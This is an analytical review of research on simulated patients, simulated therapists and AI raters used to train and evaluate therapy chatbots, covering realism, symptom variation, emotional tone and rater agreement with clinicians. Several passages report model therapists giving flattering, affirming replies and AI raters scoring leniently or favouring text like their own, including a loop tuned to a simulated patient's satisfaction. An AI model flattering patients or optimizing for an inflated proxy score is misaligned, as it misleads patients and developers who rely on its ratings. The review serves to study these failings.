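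The 18 professional and student counsellors who tried SimPatient mostly liked it. They rated the changes in the patient's state of mind 7.9 out of 10 for realism, and one said it was like talking to a person. They mainly complained that the patient was too willing to change. A professional mentioned "the perfection of the client" and pointed out that motivational interviewing is mostly needed when someone resists change or is unsure about it. A student counsellor said relapses are much more common in reality. The patient was also unconvincing when it lied about what it had done between sessions.

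PatientAct's hidden facts and forms of resistance are meant to solve these problems, and according to human raters they help considerably. Sabour and colleagues ran four simulators on 40 cases with the same AI therapist. Raters with a background in psychology scored 20 conversations from each simulator without knowing which simulator had produced them, and GPT-5.4 scored all 40. The table shows scores, from 1 to 5, for three of the simulators and for a version of PatientAct that skips the choice of reaction and behaviour.

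| | Realism: people | Realism: AI rater | Pace of disclosure: people | Pace of disclosure: AI rater | Resistance: people | Resistance: AI rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| ConsistentMI | 2.83 | 3.17 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 |
| PatientAct without reactions | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |

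People preferred the full PatientAct to the reduced version on all five criteria, while the AI rater preferred the reduced version on each. A developer who relied on the AI rater would have removed the part that makes the patient more realistic. Wang and colleagues found a similar disagreement in 2024, when two AI raters scored Patient-Ψ lower than clinicians did and GPT-4 gave its highest scores to the plain GPT-4 patient.

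Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 favours text close to the default style of GPT-4o, a related model. But GPT-4o played the patients in all the simulators, so this explanation works only if PatientAct's instructions move its output further from that style than the other simulators' instructions do.

In another of their tests, putting the whole profile back into the prompt lowered the human score for resistance from 3.82 to 2.78. This supports withholding facts from the model, which seems to work better than telling it to be reticent.

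### Simulated users give better ratings

A simulated patient that is too cooperative may also be too easily pleased, which matters to developers who use its satisfaction as a reward. The best evidence comes from customer service, not therapy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served them all. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to give all their details at once and rarely got angry.

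Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings people gave the agent after each conversation with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1's scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did. The inflated ratings were therefore the subjective ones, which are the kind a simulated patient would give after therapy.

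Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical settings. A patient may have more to be ashamed of than a customer changing a flight, and may be grateful even for a session that didn't help. So the size of the effect in therapy is unknown. The researchers also tried to fix the problem by telling a model how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

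A simulator can be difficult without being realistic. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the complicated instructions. The same could be true of simulated patients such as ResistClient, which *Beyond Compliance* (2026) presents as a tougher test for counselling models.

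### Why a realistic transcript is not enough

A fair number of clinicians approve of simulated patients. In Wang and colleagues' study, experts rated 97% of the Patient-Ψ patients at least moderately accurate. In *DiaCBT* (2025), three experts judged that simulated clients built on similar formulations were very accurate.

These ratings, however, measure whether a patient matches its formulation, and a patient can match perfectly even if it states its core belief in its second sentence. One of Wang and colleagues' experts wanted the patients to name their emotions more explicitly, which would make them match their formulations more closely. But another, who works with people from prisons, said those clients tend not to use feeling words at all.

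Simulated patients may be unrealistic as a group even if clinicians find every transcript realistic. Suppose a hundred simulated patients all sleep badly, eat too little, feel guilty and can't concentrate. Each one will resemble someone a clinician has met, but in a real group some patients would sleep well. This difference only shows up when someone counts symptoms across all the transcripts.

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, compared simulated patients with American adults. Four inexpensive models filled in a depression questionnaire 28,800 times as people from 120 demographic groups. The individual responses made sense. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated people with high scores had at least one of these. But 18.2% of the simulated people scored high enough to suggest a need for treatment, compared with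 7.5% of American adults. None of the 14,400 responses from cisgender personas were severe cases, which make up 0.6% of the adult population.

Some of the sameness comes from the study design, because each model answered repeatedly for the same 120 short descriptions. The excess of depression is harder to explain away, since Keough estimates that about half of it would remain even if the simulated patients were compared with people visiting a doctor, who are less well than the general population.

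### The average patient

*The Average Patient* (November 2026) measures how much simulated patients differ from one another separately from how ill they are. Its main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered someone in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Someone who scores 2 on every symptom and someone who scores 3 on six symptoms and 0 on the other three both total 18. The researchers compared simulated patients only with real respondents who had the same total. To measure variation, they took pairs of people with equal totals and added up the differences between their answers. The two people above differ by 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12 points.

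Researchers tested 17 models on eight questionnaires, including ones for anxiety, trauma, obsessions and eating disorders. Wherever they had enough data to compare variation, real respondents differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated patients did. On most of the questionnaires, simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Among simulated PHQ-9 responses with total scores from 15 to 24, between 99.1% and 100% included all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. Only 47 to 62% of comparable real respondents reported every symptom, depending on the questionnaire and total scores.

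According to the researchers, a model gives each symptom the level typical of the condition and severity in its prompt. If it scores all nine PHQ-9 items 2 for "moderate depression", the total is 18, but the range for moderate depression is 10 to 14. Models prompted with "moderate" had a median total of 17. Those prompted with "mild" had a median of 12, above the mild range, which ends at 9.

The exceptions fit this explanation too. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, the models reported fainting in 21% of responses, compared with 76% for real respondents with the same total scores, presumably because fainting isn't a typical complaint. So the models exaggerate typical symptoms and underreport others, rather than agreeing with every question.

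The study also works out a limit on how much simulated patients can differ, which it calls an information budget. Information theory measures variety in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and two bits are enough for four. A prompt that names one of four severities therefore carries at most two bits. Any other difference between patients has to come from randomness in the model's answers:

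H(X) ≤ H(Π) + H(X₁ | Π) + H(X₂ | Π) + … + H(X₉ | Π)

Here X is the completed questionnaire and Π is the persona in the prompt. H(X) measures, in bits, how much the completed questionnaires vary, and each term on the right with a bar measures the randomness left in one answer once the persona is fixed.

The models' answers varied less than those of real respondents with the same totals. They averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits of entropy per answer, depending on the model, so nine answers add at most about 6.6 bits. With the two bits from the persona, even the most variable model has fewer than nine bits. The real respondents averaged 1.15 to 1.51 bits per answer, or more than ten bits over nine answers.

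A longer persona raises the limit on how much simulated patients' answers can vary, but it only helps if the model uses the extra information. The researchers gave the models 400 detailed intake forms from CACTUS, a collection of simulated counselling clients. These forms provide up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68% of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real respondents. Adding a biography to the one-line persona, or telling the model that people with the same severity differ, also made only a small difference.

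When researchers added enough noise to make the simulated patients vary as much as real people, the relationships between the simulated patients' symptoms became even less realistic. Symptoms tend to occur in groups, and random changes break those groups up.

None of the 17 models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. But larger models did not reliably produce more variation than smaller ones in the same family, and no combination of model and settings produced more than 57% of the variation found among real people.

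People who pretend to be ill seem to leave some symptoms out. The study used data from 154 university students who had answered a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of trauma. Of these, 69 had been injured, physically or psychologically, and another 39 were healthy but were told to fake an injury to get a reduction in tuition fees. The fakers answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models told to play an injured student did so at most 37% as often. This is one small study of students, but it suggests that an actor playing a standardized patient might get the pattern of symptoms roughly right without special effort.

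### The effect on a psychiatric interviewer

A simulated patient with every symptom is a poor test for a model that conducts intake interviews. The researchers built a simple assessment agent that asks one question about each PHQ-9 symptom and then scores the answers. When the patients' prompts specified only a severity, 97.5 to 100% of interviews appeared to show all eight non-suicidal symptoms, so an agent that marked every symptom as present regardless of the answers would have done just as well.

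The researchers then gave the models symptom profiles from real people in an American health survey, as private background for the models to put into words. These simulated patients lacked 18.8% of the symptoms. The assessment agent correctly identified 96 to 98% of symptoms as present or absent, compared with the 81% it would have scored by marking every symptom as present.

The effect on severity accuracy was the opposite. The agent put 42 to 61% of the patients with real profiles in the right severity range, but only 20 to 26% of those told what severity to play. Much of that difference comes from the simulation, since a model told to play mild depression describes something worse. The same simulated patients can therefore overstate an interviewer's skill at recognizing symptoms and understate its skill at judging severity.

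Real profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation in the interviews. Profiles generated by a statistical model of the survey answers worked similarly, which helps developers who can't use real data. Some of the remaining variation is lost when the language model turns a profile into speech. Five graduate students read 64 of the transcripts, and when a patient's profile gave a symptom on "several days", they rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. Real profiles also lack information about how a person behaves in a session, so a simulated patient with realistic symptoms can still list them all in the first minute.

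### Hiding things, leaving and cultural range

Real patients often hide what a clinician most needs to know. In *The Average Patient*, between 95% and 100% of the interviews with simulated patients told they had moderate or worse depression disclosed thoughts of being better off dead. The interviewer asked about this directly, but an interviewer who always gets a frank answer gets no practice at noticing an evasive one. With other personas, the models reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire much less often, in 0 to 20% of responses for the CACTUS clients, but nothing in the results suggests that these simulated patients had such thoughts and denied them. Comparing questionnaires also can't show how much real patients conceal, because a questionnaire records only what people admit.

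PatientAct comes closer, because a developer could give suicidal thoughts a high trust threshold, so the therapist would have to uncover them. But Sabour and colleagues' raters judged the general pace of disclosure, not whether patients hid a danger believably.

Safety filters can also remove what a simulated patient says. One cloud platform's filter deleted a model's answer to the suicide question in 78.8% of the interviews with severity personas. In a direct test, it even blocked the sentence in which a patient denies having suicidal thoughts. A developer could easily mistake the missing answers for reluctance to talk.

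There is less evidence on dropout, partly because these simulations give patients little chance to leave. TherapyGym's conversations last ten turns and PatientAct's tests last 15, however badly the therapist does. In SimPatient, the counsellor decides when to end the session. A real patient who feels insulted can stop replying or not come back, but a conversation of fixed length can't show whether a simulated patient would quit at the same point.

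Simulated patients may also not reflect the cultural range of real ones. Sabour and colleagues tested PatientAct only in English and with one underlying model, and warn that its profiles may under-represent how people outside the West experience distress. In the SimPatient study, participants could usually identify the simulated patient's gender and occupation, but not age, ethnicity or personality type. This may not be a flaw, because someone talking about drinking won't necessarily reveal those traits.

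Keough's results are more worrying because they can be compared with a population. Black American adults score on average 0.33 points higher than White adults on the depression questionnaire, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. Neither difference appeared reliably in the simulated responses. Gender identity had a large effect instead, as all 16 severely depressed responses came from transgender personas. There are no national figures to check the transgender scores against, so nobody can tell how far off they are. But a developer who used these patients would find severe depression in only one small group.

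### Which differences matter

A simulator can have many of these faults and still be useful for a particular job. If a therapy model is learning to set an agenda, it probably doesn't matter that its patients have too many symptoms, but it does matter whether they ever object to the agenda. An intake interviewer may be able to train on patients who answer every question willingly, but not on patients who have every symptom, because it has to learn to find out which symptoms a patient has.

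Trainee therapists usually practise on each other, which the experts in Wang and colleagues' first interviews considered unrealistic. The clinicians who later tried Patient-Ψ rated its patients more realistic than traditional training methods, by 1.3 on the same scale from −2 to 2. Simulated patients are also good for repeating an experiment exactly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many systems quickly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

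Using several simulators can help, but less so if they behave alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real people who had asked a chatbot for help with coding or writing. It looked for two kinds of gap: behaviour that people showed but a simulator lacked, and behaviour that a simulator showed but people rarely did. Most of the simulators resembled each other. If the same is true of simulated patients, a therapy model that does well with three of them may have passed nearly the same test three times. Combining two simulators with different gaps matched real users more closely than using either alone, so a developer should choose a second simulated patient that behaves differently from the first.

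## How do simulated therapists differ from real ones?

Even if a simulated patient is perfectly realistic, the habits of the simulated therapist can end up in the trained model.

### Where simulated therapists enter training

Simulated therapists' habits reach a trained model most directly through examples. Developers often start by training a model to imitate good sessions, which another language model usually writes because recordings are scarce. Tahir's transcripts came from a single model playing both roles. *Cactus* (2024) is a ready-made collection of more than 31,000 CBT sessions written this way. If the therapist in such a collection opens every reply with praise, the trained model learns to do the same, because it is trained to imitate everything in the examples.

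Simulated therapists also supply the replies and conversations that AI raters compare. In TherapyGym, the model being trained produces these conversations. If it gives the accountant advice in its first reply in all four conversations in a group, comparing them does nothing to discourage the habit.

A less obvious use is testing the raters. Huang and colleagues validated theirs mainly on sessions with model therapists. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* that most similar studies have also scored synthetic, role-played or model-generated dialogue. A rater that agrees with clinicians about such fluent text may still underrate a human therapist's short, half-finished question. The validation would not reveal this, and training could then steer the model away from talking like a human therapist.

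### Emotional tone

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, compared how emotions changed during simulated CBT sessions from CACTUS and during sessions posted on YouTube and Vimeo. They found 76 videos, kept the 58 about the three most common problems (anxiety, low self-esteem and relationships), and drew ten separate samples of simulated sessions with the same mix of problems.

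The researchers measured emotion with a list that scores each word from −1 to 1 on valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how agitated or energetic it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). To trace each speaker's emotional arc, they averaged the scores within a ten-word window that moved one word at a time through everything the speaker said. They then calculated the arc's average, how much it varied (its standard deviation) and how quickly it returned to the speaker's usual level after a shift.

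| | Filmed therapists | Simulated therapists | Filmed patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence | 0.230 | 0.307 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Variation in valence | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.152 |
| Variation in arousal | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Speed of return in valence | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The simulated therapists sound more cheerful than the filmed ones, and their tone changes less. Both differences were statistically significant in all ten samples. The paper's summary that real sessions vary more emotionally is right about therapists but only partly right about patients. Simulated patients varied less in arousal, significantly in six samples, but if anything varied more in valence. The clearest difference between simulated and real patients was that the simulated ones recovered faster from shifts in valence, which fits the evidence that they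 improve too quickly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate therapists better than patients. This is true of how quickly their emotions shift and recover, but not of average emotional valence, where only the simulated patients match real ones.

They also measured how closely the emotional arcs of different sessions resembled each other. For patients' valence, the average correlation between a filmed and a simulated patient was 0.014, almost the same as between two filmed patients (0.015), so it is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the simulations failed to reproduce real emotional arcs. I would put more weight on the correlation between two simulated patients, which was 0.215. Simulated therapists also resembled each other (0.137) more than filmed ones did (0.004). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that simulated sessions tend to follow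 a common course, which a model imitating them could learn as the normal shape of therapy.

The filmed sessions are an unreliable standard, though. Some of the videos are probably demonstrations with actors, since the search terms included "CBT role play" and 91% of the patients had a positive attitude to the session. The videos also contain speech, with false starts and repetitions, while the simulated sessions are written text.

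Scoring single words also misses much of what a therapist does. The paper's example of low dominance in a real therapist begins, "Let me stop you right there," although interrupting someone is assertive. The data also don't show whether a more cheerful, even-tempered therapist helps patients less.

### Advice, questions and pacing

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all now obsolete, as therapists using motivational interviewing. They compared the models with a public collection of 259 human sessions that experts had sorted into high and low quality. An AI classifier labelled each therapist's statements using 13 kinds of behaviour, such as solving problems, asking about emotions or reflecting back what the patient said.

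GPT-4 used problem-solving in about 48% of its replies, 27 percentage points more than therapists in low-quality sessions, who used it more than those in high-quality sessions. It also began planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average human therapist and asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions. When patients expressed negative emotions, all but the smallest model responded with more problem-solving than human therapists did. Good human therapists were more likely to reflect the emotion back.

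The models did some things well. They reflected patients' emotions and strengths more often than the average therapist did, and most of them pointed out a patient's strengths when the patient talked about changing a harmful habit. But all four mentioned strengths more often than even the high-quality therapists did, which may be too often.

Chiu and colleagues suspect that RLHF leads the models to give too much advice, because the people who rate replies usually judge whether the next reply is helpful. These raters aren't therapists, and they don't see whether the person changes over time. The study didn't test this explanation, but it did show that instructions can change the behavior. An added instruction reduced GPT-4's problem-solving from 48% to 27% and raised its questions about experiences from 30% to 57%. The other models followed such instructions less reliably.

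*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bedi, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models with licensed therapists, using 17 filmed CBT sessions in which the therapists treated actors. At each of the therapist's turns, each model wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. GPT-4o then scored the therapists and the models on six CTRS skills. Another automated measure scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it explored the patient's feelings and on how well it put into words what the patient seemed to feel.

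| | Therapists | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.29 | 2.59 | 3.29 | 2.35 | 3.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.76 | 2.82 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.76 |
| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 2.82 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 3.06 | 2.71 | 3.88 | 2.47 | 3.88 |
| Focus | 3.53 | 2.47 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 2.12 | 2.71 |
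| Strategy | 3.29 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.71 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| Exploring feelings (0–2) | 0.91 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 0.78 | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| Interpreting feelings (0–2) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The therapists outscored the models on every CTRS skill except guided discovery, where Mistral and Qwen scored higher. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models try to help patients reflect on themselves. But Mistral and Qwen explored feelings the least, and the three models that asked about feelings in almost every reply scored below the therapists on guided discovery. So it's unclear what raised GPT-4o's scores for this skill. TherapyGym's two practitioners also agreed least on guided discovery.

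The method puts the models at a disadvantage because the actor always responds to the human therapist's reply. A model can't pursue a strategy if the patient never answers its questions. The researchers also tested versions of the models with written CBT guidelines, and these mostly scored lower. But these versions saw only the last three turns of the conversation, so the shorter memory may have lowered their scores, rather than the guidelines.

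Bedi and colleagues read the replies and found that the simulated therapists gave longer ones than the real therapists and often began by agreeing with the patient. GPT-4o-mini told one patient, "Absolutely, your feelings and decisions should be what matter most". Such agreement may comfort the patient, but CBT often requires the therapist to question what the patient has just said.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, used 154 high-quality sessions from the collection that Chiu and colleagues had used. GPT-4o-mini wrote an alternative to each of the 3,706 therapist turns. The average similarity in meaning between the two replies was 0.29, where 1 means identical. An automated tool rated how well the model's replies fitted the conversation at 0.72 out of 1. The two scores were unrelated,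 and the researchers did not score the model's replies on a clinical scale.

Neither score shows whether the model is a good therapist, because two experienced therapists would also word their replies differently, and the study has no second therapist for comparison. Teferra and colleagues report that both scores fell as sessions went on, and suggest that the model loses track of long conversations. The average decline was 0.0005. If that is per therapist turn, it adds up to about 0.01 over a typical session of 24 turns, which is too little to matter.

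Their reading of the least similar replies is more useful. The therapists more often clarified something, asked a direct follow-up question or brought the session to a close. The model tended to express empathy and reflect before moving on, and it used far more words. A trained model with this habit could spend much of a ten-turn session acknowledging the patient's difficulties.

The studies disagree about how often simulated therapists ask questions. GPT-4 asked too few in 2024, while GPT-4o-mini ended up asking about feelings almost every time in the CBT sessions. One extra instruction nearly doubled the number of questions GPT-4 asked, so the number probably depends a lot on the model and its prompt. The studies more consistently find that simulated therapists give long, affirming replies.

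### Where models score higher than people

Human raters have also given model therapists high marks, though for different skills. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment at Aarhus University in which 65 mildly distressed students each had a 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts. The chatbot averaged 38.1 out of 66, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across 18 earlier studies. It scored at least 40, the usual threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions.

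The chatbot scored by the Aarhus raters did better than human therapists on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, and worse on identifying key beliefs, guiding discovery and adapting its methods to the person. GPT-4o's scores in the study by Bedi and colleagues showed nearly the reverse. The models and patients also differed between the two studies, so the rater may not be the only reason for the difference in results. The Aarhus raters also knew they were rating a chatbot, and the human therapists' scores came from other studies with other patients.

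A more elaborate system from the company Limbic combines a language model with a separate layer for clinical reasoning. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), who work at Limbic, found in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* that the system's CBT agents scored higher on the CTRS than licensed therapists in a randomized, double-blind trial. The trial had 227 participants and six human therapists, and all sessions took place in text, according to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*. Typing removes a therapist's voice and face from the comparison, so the result may not hold for spoken therapy, but it shows that a simulated therapist isn't necessarily worse than a real one.

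### A closed loop of therapist, expert and patient

Witte, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Using Llama-3 to Refine Psychotherapy in Silico*, had one Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters play a therapist, a patient and an expert supervisor. After each of six sessions, the patient rated its satisfaction from 0 to 100, and the supervisor read the conversation and gave feedback. The therapist's prompt for the next session included that feedback and an instruction to use it to increase the patient's satisfaction. The researchers changed only the prompts and did not train the model, but the loop works much like training with the patient's satisfaction as the reward.

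The researchers set the simulated patient's starting satisfaction at 30 in its prompt. Satisfaction rose more with the expert's feedback than with no feedback or with generic feedback, such as a reminder to pay closer attention to the patient's needs.

The simulated patient then read 50 excerpts from transcripts of real therapy and rated three possible next replies for each: the real therapist's, the model's, and a version of the therapist's reply that the model had revised with expert feedback. The simulated patient rated the model's reply above the therapist's, and the revised reply highest.

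The prompts largely explain why the expert's feedback worked better than a vague reminder. The expert had to consider whether the therapist gave actionable advice, seemed to understand the patient and identified goals to work towards. The patient had to consider whether it got actionable advice, felt understood and had clearer goals, so the expert was in effect telling the therapist how the patient would judge it.

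The criteria also favour replies that try to do everything at once. Asking the accountant what went through her mind gives no advice and sets no goal, while the reply suggesting a hot bath at least gives her something to act on. A simulated patient that follows the rating prompt could therefore score the hot-bath reply higher, and the loop would encourage the habit that Chiu and colleagues found more often in low-quality sessions. A model's bias toward text like its own may have raised the scores further.

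The experiment shows that one model can use another's criticism to write replies that better meet a stated list of criteria, which is useful if the list is right. We don't know whether the patients in the transcripts would have preferred the revised replies, because nobody asked them or any other human. Witte and colleagues plan to add human ratings. An easier first check would be to give the simulated expert and the simulated patient different criteria and see how much of the preference for the revised replies remains.

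### Simulated trainees and AI supervision

In *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) built a larger loop to explore how AI could help train human therapists. Its 2,100 sessions, all in Italian, use three simulated patients based on published cases of major depression, generalized anxiety and borderline personality disorder. A simulated trainee interviews the patient and chooses one of four diagnoses. An AI mentor then reads the transcript, scores the trainee on the CTRS and gives feedback. The trainee can then change the diagnosis.

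Rizzi and colleagues designed their simulated trainee to be mediocre. They took the scores of 413 community clinicians in 1,264 real CBT sessions, which averaged 31 out of 66, and wrote the typical level of each skill into the prompt. For example, the trainee should set a vague or incomplete agenda. But in six of the seven setups, the mentor's average scores ranged from 41 to 56, so most of these trainees would count as competent or better.

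The models may be unable to play a mediocre therapist, or the mentor may be too generous. In each of those six setups, one model played all three roles, so the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. Differences between the models suggest that the mentor is at least partly responsible. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest, gave its text-based trainees the highest average CTRS score (56), including a perfect 6 for understanding. Yet its trainees were by far the worst at naming the patient's symptoms, with an accuracy of 19 to 26% after correction for chance. Qwen3.6-35B's trainees reached about 96% but got the lowest CTRS average of the six, 41.

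Only the setup in which patient and trainee spoke directly to each other, without converting speech to text, matched the human average, with a score of 30. The researchers suggest that hesitation and pacing make it harder to sound competent. But this setup also used a different model as mentor, which may just have been a stricter rater.

Feedback improved diagnostic accuracy in five of the seven setups. Most of the gain came from borderline personality disorder, where accuracy across all setups rose from 65% to 83%. For depression, accuracy fell from 91% to 83%, mainly because trainees switched their diagnosis to anxiety.

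The two setups in which feedback lowered overall accuracy both used Gemma-4-E2B, one with text and one with synthesized speech. Trainees using this model abandoned 12 to 16% of their correct diagnoses after the mentor's feedback, compared with about 5% for Qwen3.5-9B and almost none for the other models. Rizzi and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to treat feedback as an order to change their answer. But the mentor was the same small model, so the cause may instead be worse advice. Pairing a small trainee with a large mentor, and the reverse, would show whether the trainee's deference or the mentor's advice lowers accuracy.

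## How closely do AI raters agree with clinicians?

Clinicians often judge the same conversation differently, so an AI rater can't match all of them. A fairer standard is how closely clinicians agree with each other, sometimes called the human ceiling.

### How much clinicians disagree

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked six licensed clinicians to compare two replies to each of 100 Reddit posts by people seeking mental health support. A small Mistral model wrote one reply, and a version of it trained for therapy wrote the other. The clinicians didn't know which model wrote which reply. They picked the better reply or called it a tie on each of seven criteria.

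AI raters and clinicians agreed very little. Their kappa scores were 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The AI rater, GPT-5, judged each pair while playing 50 different patients, and the majority of those judgments was its final rating. On safety, it matched the clinicians' majority in 71.6% of the questions with a clear winner, somewhat less often than a single clinician matched the majority of the other five (80.0%). On overall preference, it seemed to do slightly better than a single clinician, with 70.3% against 65.5%.

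The result for overall preference is nearly worthless, though, because GPT-5 chose the trained model's reply every time. Most clinicians preferred that reply in 64 of the 91 questions with a clear winner, so GPT-5 agreed with the majority on those and disagreed on the other 27. Its agreement with the clinicians, corrected for chance, is zero. GPT-5's preference isn't surprising, since it also supplied the preference labels used to train that model.

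When clinicians agree this little, a rater that always gives the most common answer, without reading the replies, can agree with clinicians as much as they agree with each other. Developers who compare an AI rater with clinicians should therefore also report how well this simple strategy would do.

### Ranking, matching scores and leniency

An AI rater that scores every reply a point too high can still rank the replies perfectly. A rater that gets the average score right but the ranking wrong is worse for training. If a clinician scores three replies 2, 3 and 4 and an AI rater scores them 4, 3 and 2, the averages match, but the ranking is backwards and a model that learned from it would get worse.

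Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, measured these errors separately. They took 1,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one reply from the original dataset and nine from language models. Four AI raters and three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes.

The table shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also TherapyGym's rater. The table excludes replies by another Claude model. For ranking and for matching scores, 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is conventionally considered poor. Leniency is measured in points on the five-point scale.

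| | Ranking the sources of replies | Matching the experts' scores | Leniency | Ranking single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.88 | 0.84 | +0.25 | 0.60 |
| Informativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.74 | +0.43 | 0.59 |
| Empathy | 0.91 | 0.47 | +0.64 | 0.48 |
| Understanding | 0.79 | 0.81 | +0.03 | 0.33 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.05 | 0.33 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.42 |

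Badawi and colleagues conclude that AI raters are reliable for guidance and informativeness but unreliable for safety and relevance, and that their reliability for empathy is less certain. Results from the other three raters, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, support this. All four were good at ranking for guidance and informativeness (0.85 to 0.95) and for empathy (0.84 to 0.91), but they scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points too high. For safety, the ranking figures ran from 0.26 to 0.69, with Claude's the highest.

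These ranking figures overstate how well the raters would do in training. Badawi and colleagues averaged each source's scores over all 1,000 messages before comparing them. A rater can misjudge many individual replies and still rank the averages correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The first column therefore shows that Claude can tell which chatbot is more empathetic overall, which is useful for choosing between chatbots. Even this is less certain than Claude's 0.91 on empathy suggests, because that figure is based on only nine averages and its margin of error runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

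Training depends on scores for individual replies or conversations. The last column shows agreement on single replies, calculated with the same formula from the errors and spreads that Badawi and colleagues published for them. Agreement falls to about 0.6 for guidance and 0.48 for empathy. It falls furthest for understanding, from 0.79 to 0.33, so Claude is poor at judging whether a particular reply showed an understanding of what the patient meant.

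As with TherapyGym's validation, even the last column may overstate the agreement to expect in GRPO, because the replies came from sources of very different quality. But the experts may not have agreed much on single replies either. The paper doesn't report how well they agreed with each other, so there is no human benchmark for any of these figures.

Lenient scoring can become a problem even for GRPO, which only compares conversations, because scores can't rise above 5. GPT-4o gave six of the nine models an average of at least 4.88 for empathy, while the experts' averages for the same six ranged from 3.82 to 4.60. When scores are this close to the maximum, a better reply can't score much higher than a worse one, and the two may tie, leaving the model nothing to learn from the comparison.

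The experts judged nearly all the replies safe, and the nine models' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. Models that differ so little are hard to rank, so the low agreement on safety doesn't show that AI raters overlook danger. Testing whether they do would require replies that are often dangerous.

### Replies to people with psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from people with delusions or hallucinations, and had four general-purpose chatbots answer each one. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about the 64 replies, such as whether a reply confirms the delusion or fails to suggest professional help.

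Two people answered all the questions separately, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their differences to produce a consensus. The best AI rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with that consensus at a kappa of 0.75, followed by Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker raters to Gemini didn't help.

Gemini's agreement with the human consensus (0.75) was slightly lower than the two people's agreement with each other (0.80). The real gap is probably larger than 0.05, because both people helped to write the consensus and each probably agreed with it more than with the other person. The two people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training of their own. The study therefore shows that an AI rater can apply clinicians' criteria much as a careful lay reader does, but it doesn't show that a psychiatrist would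 give the same answers.

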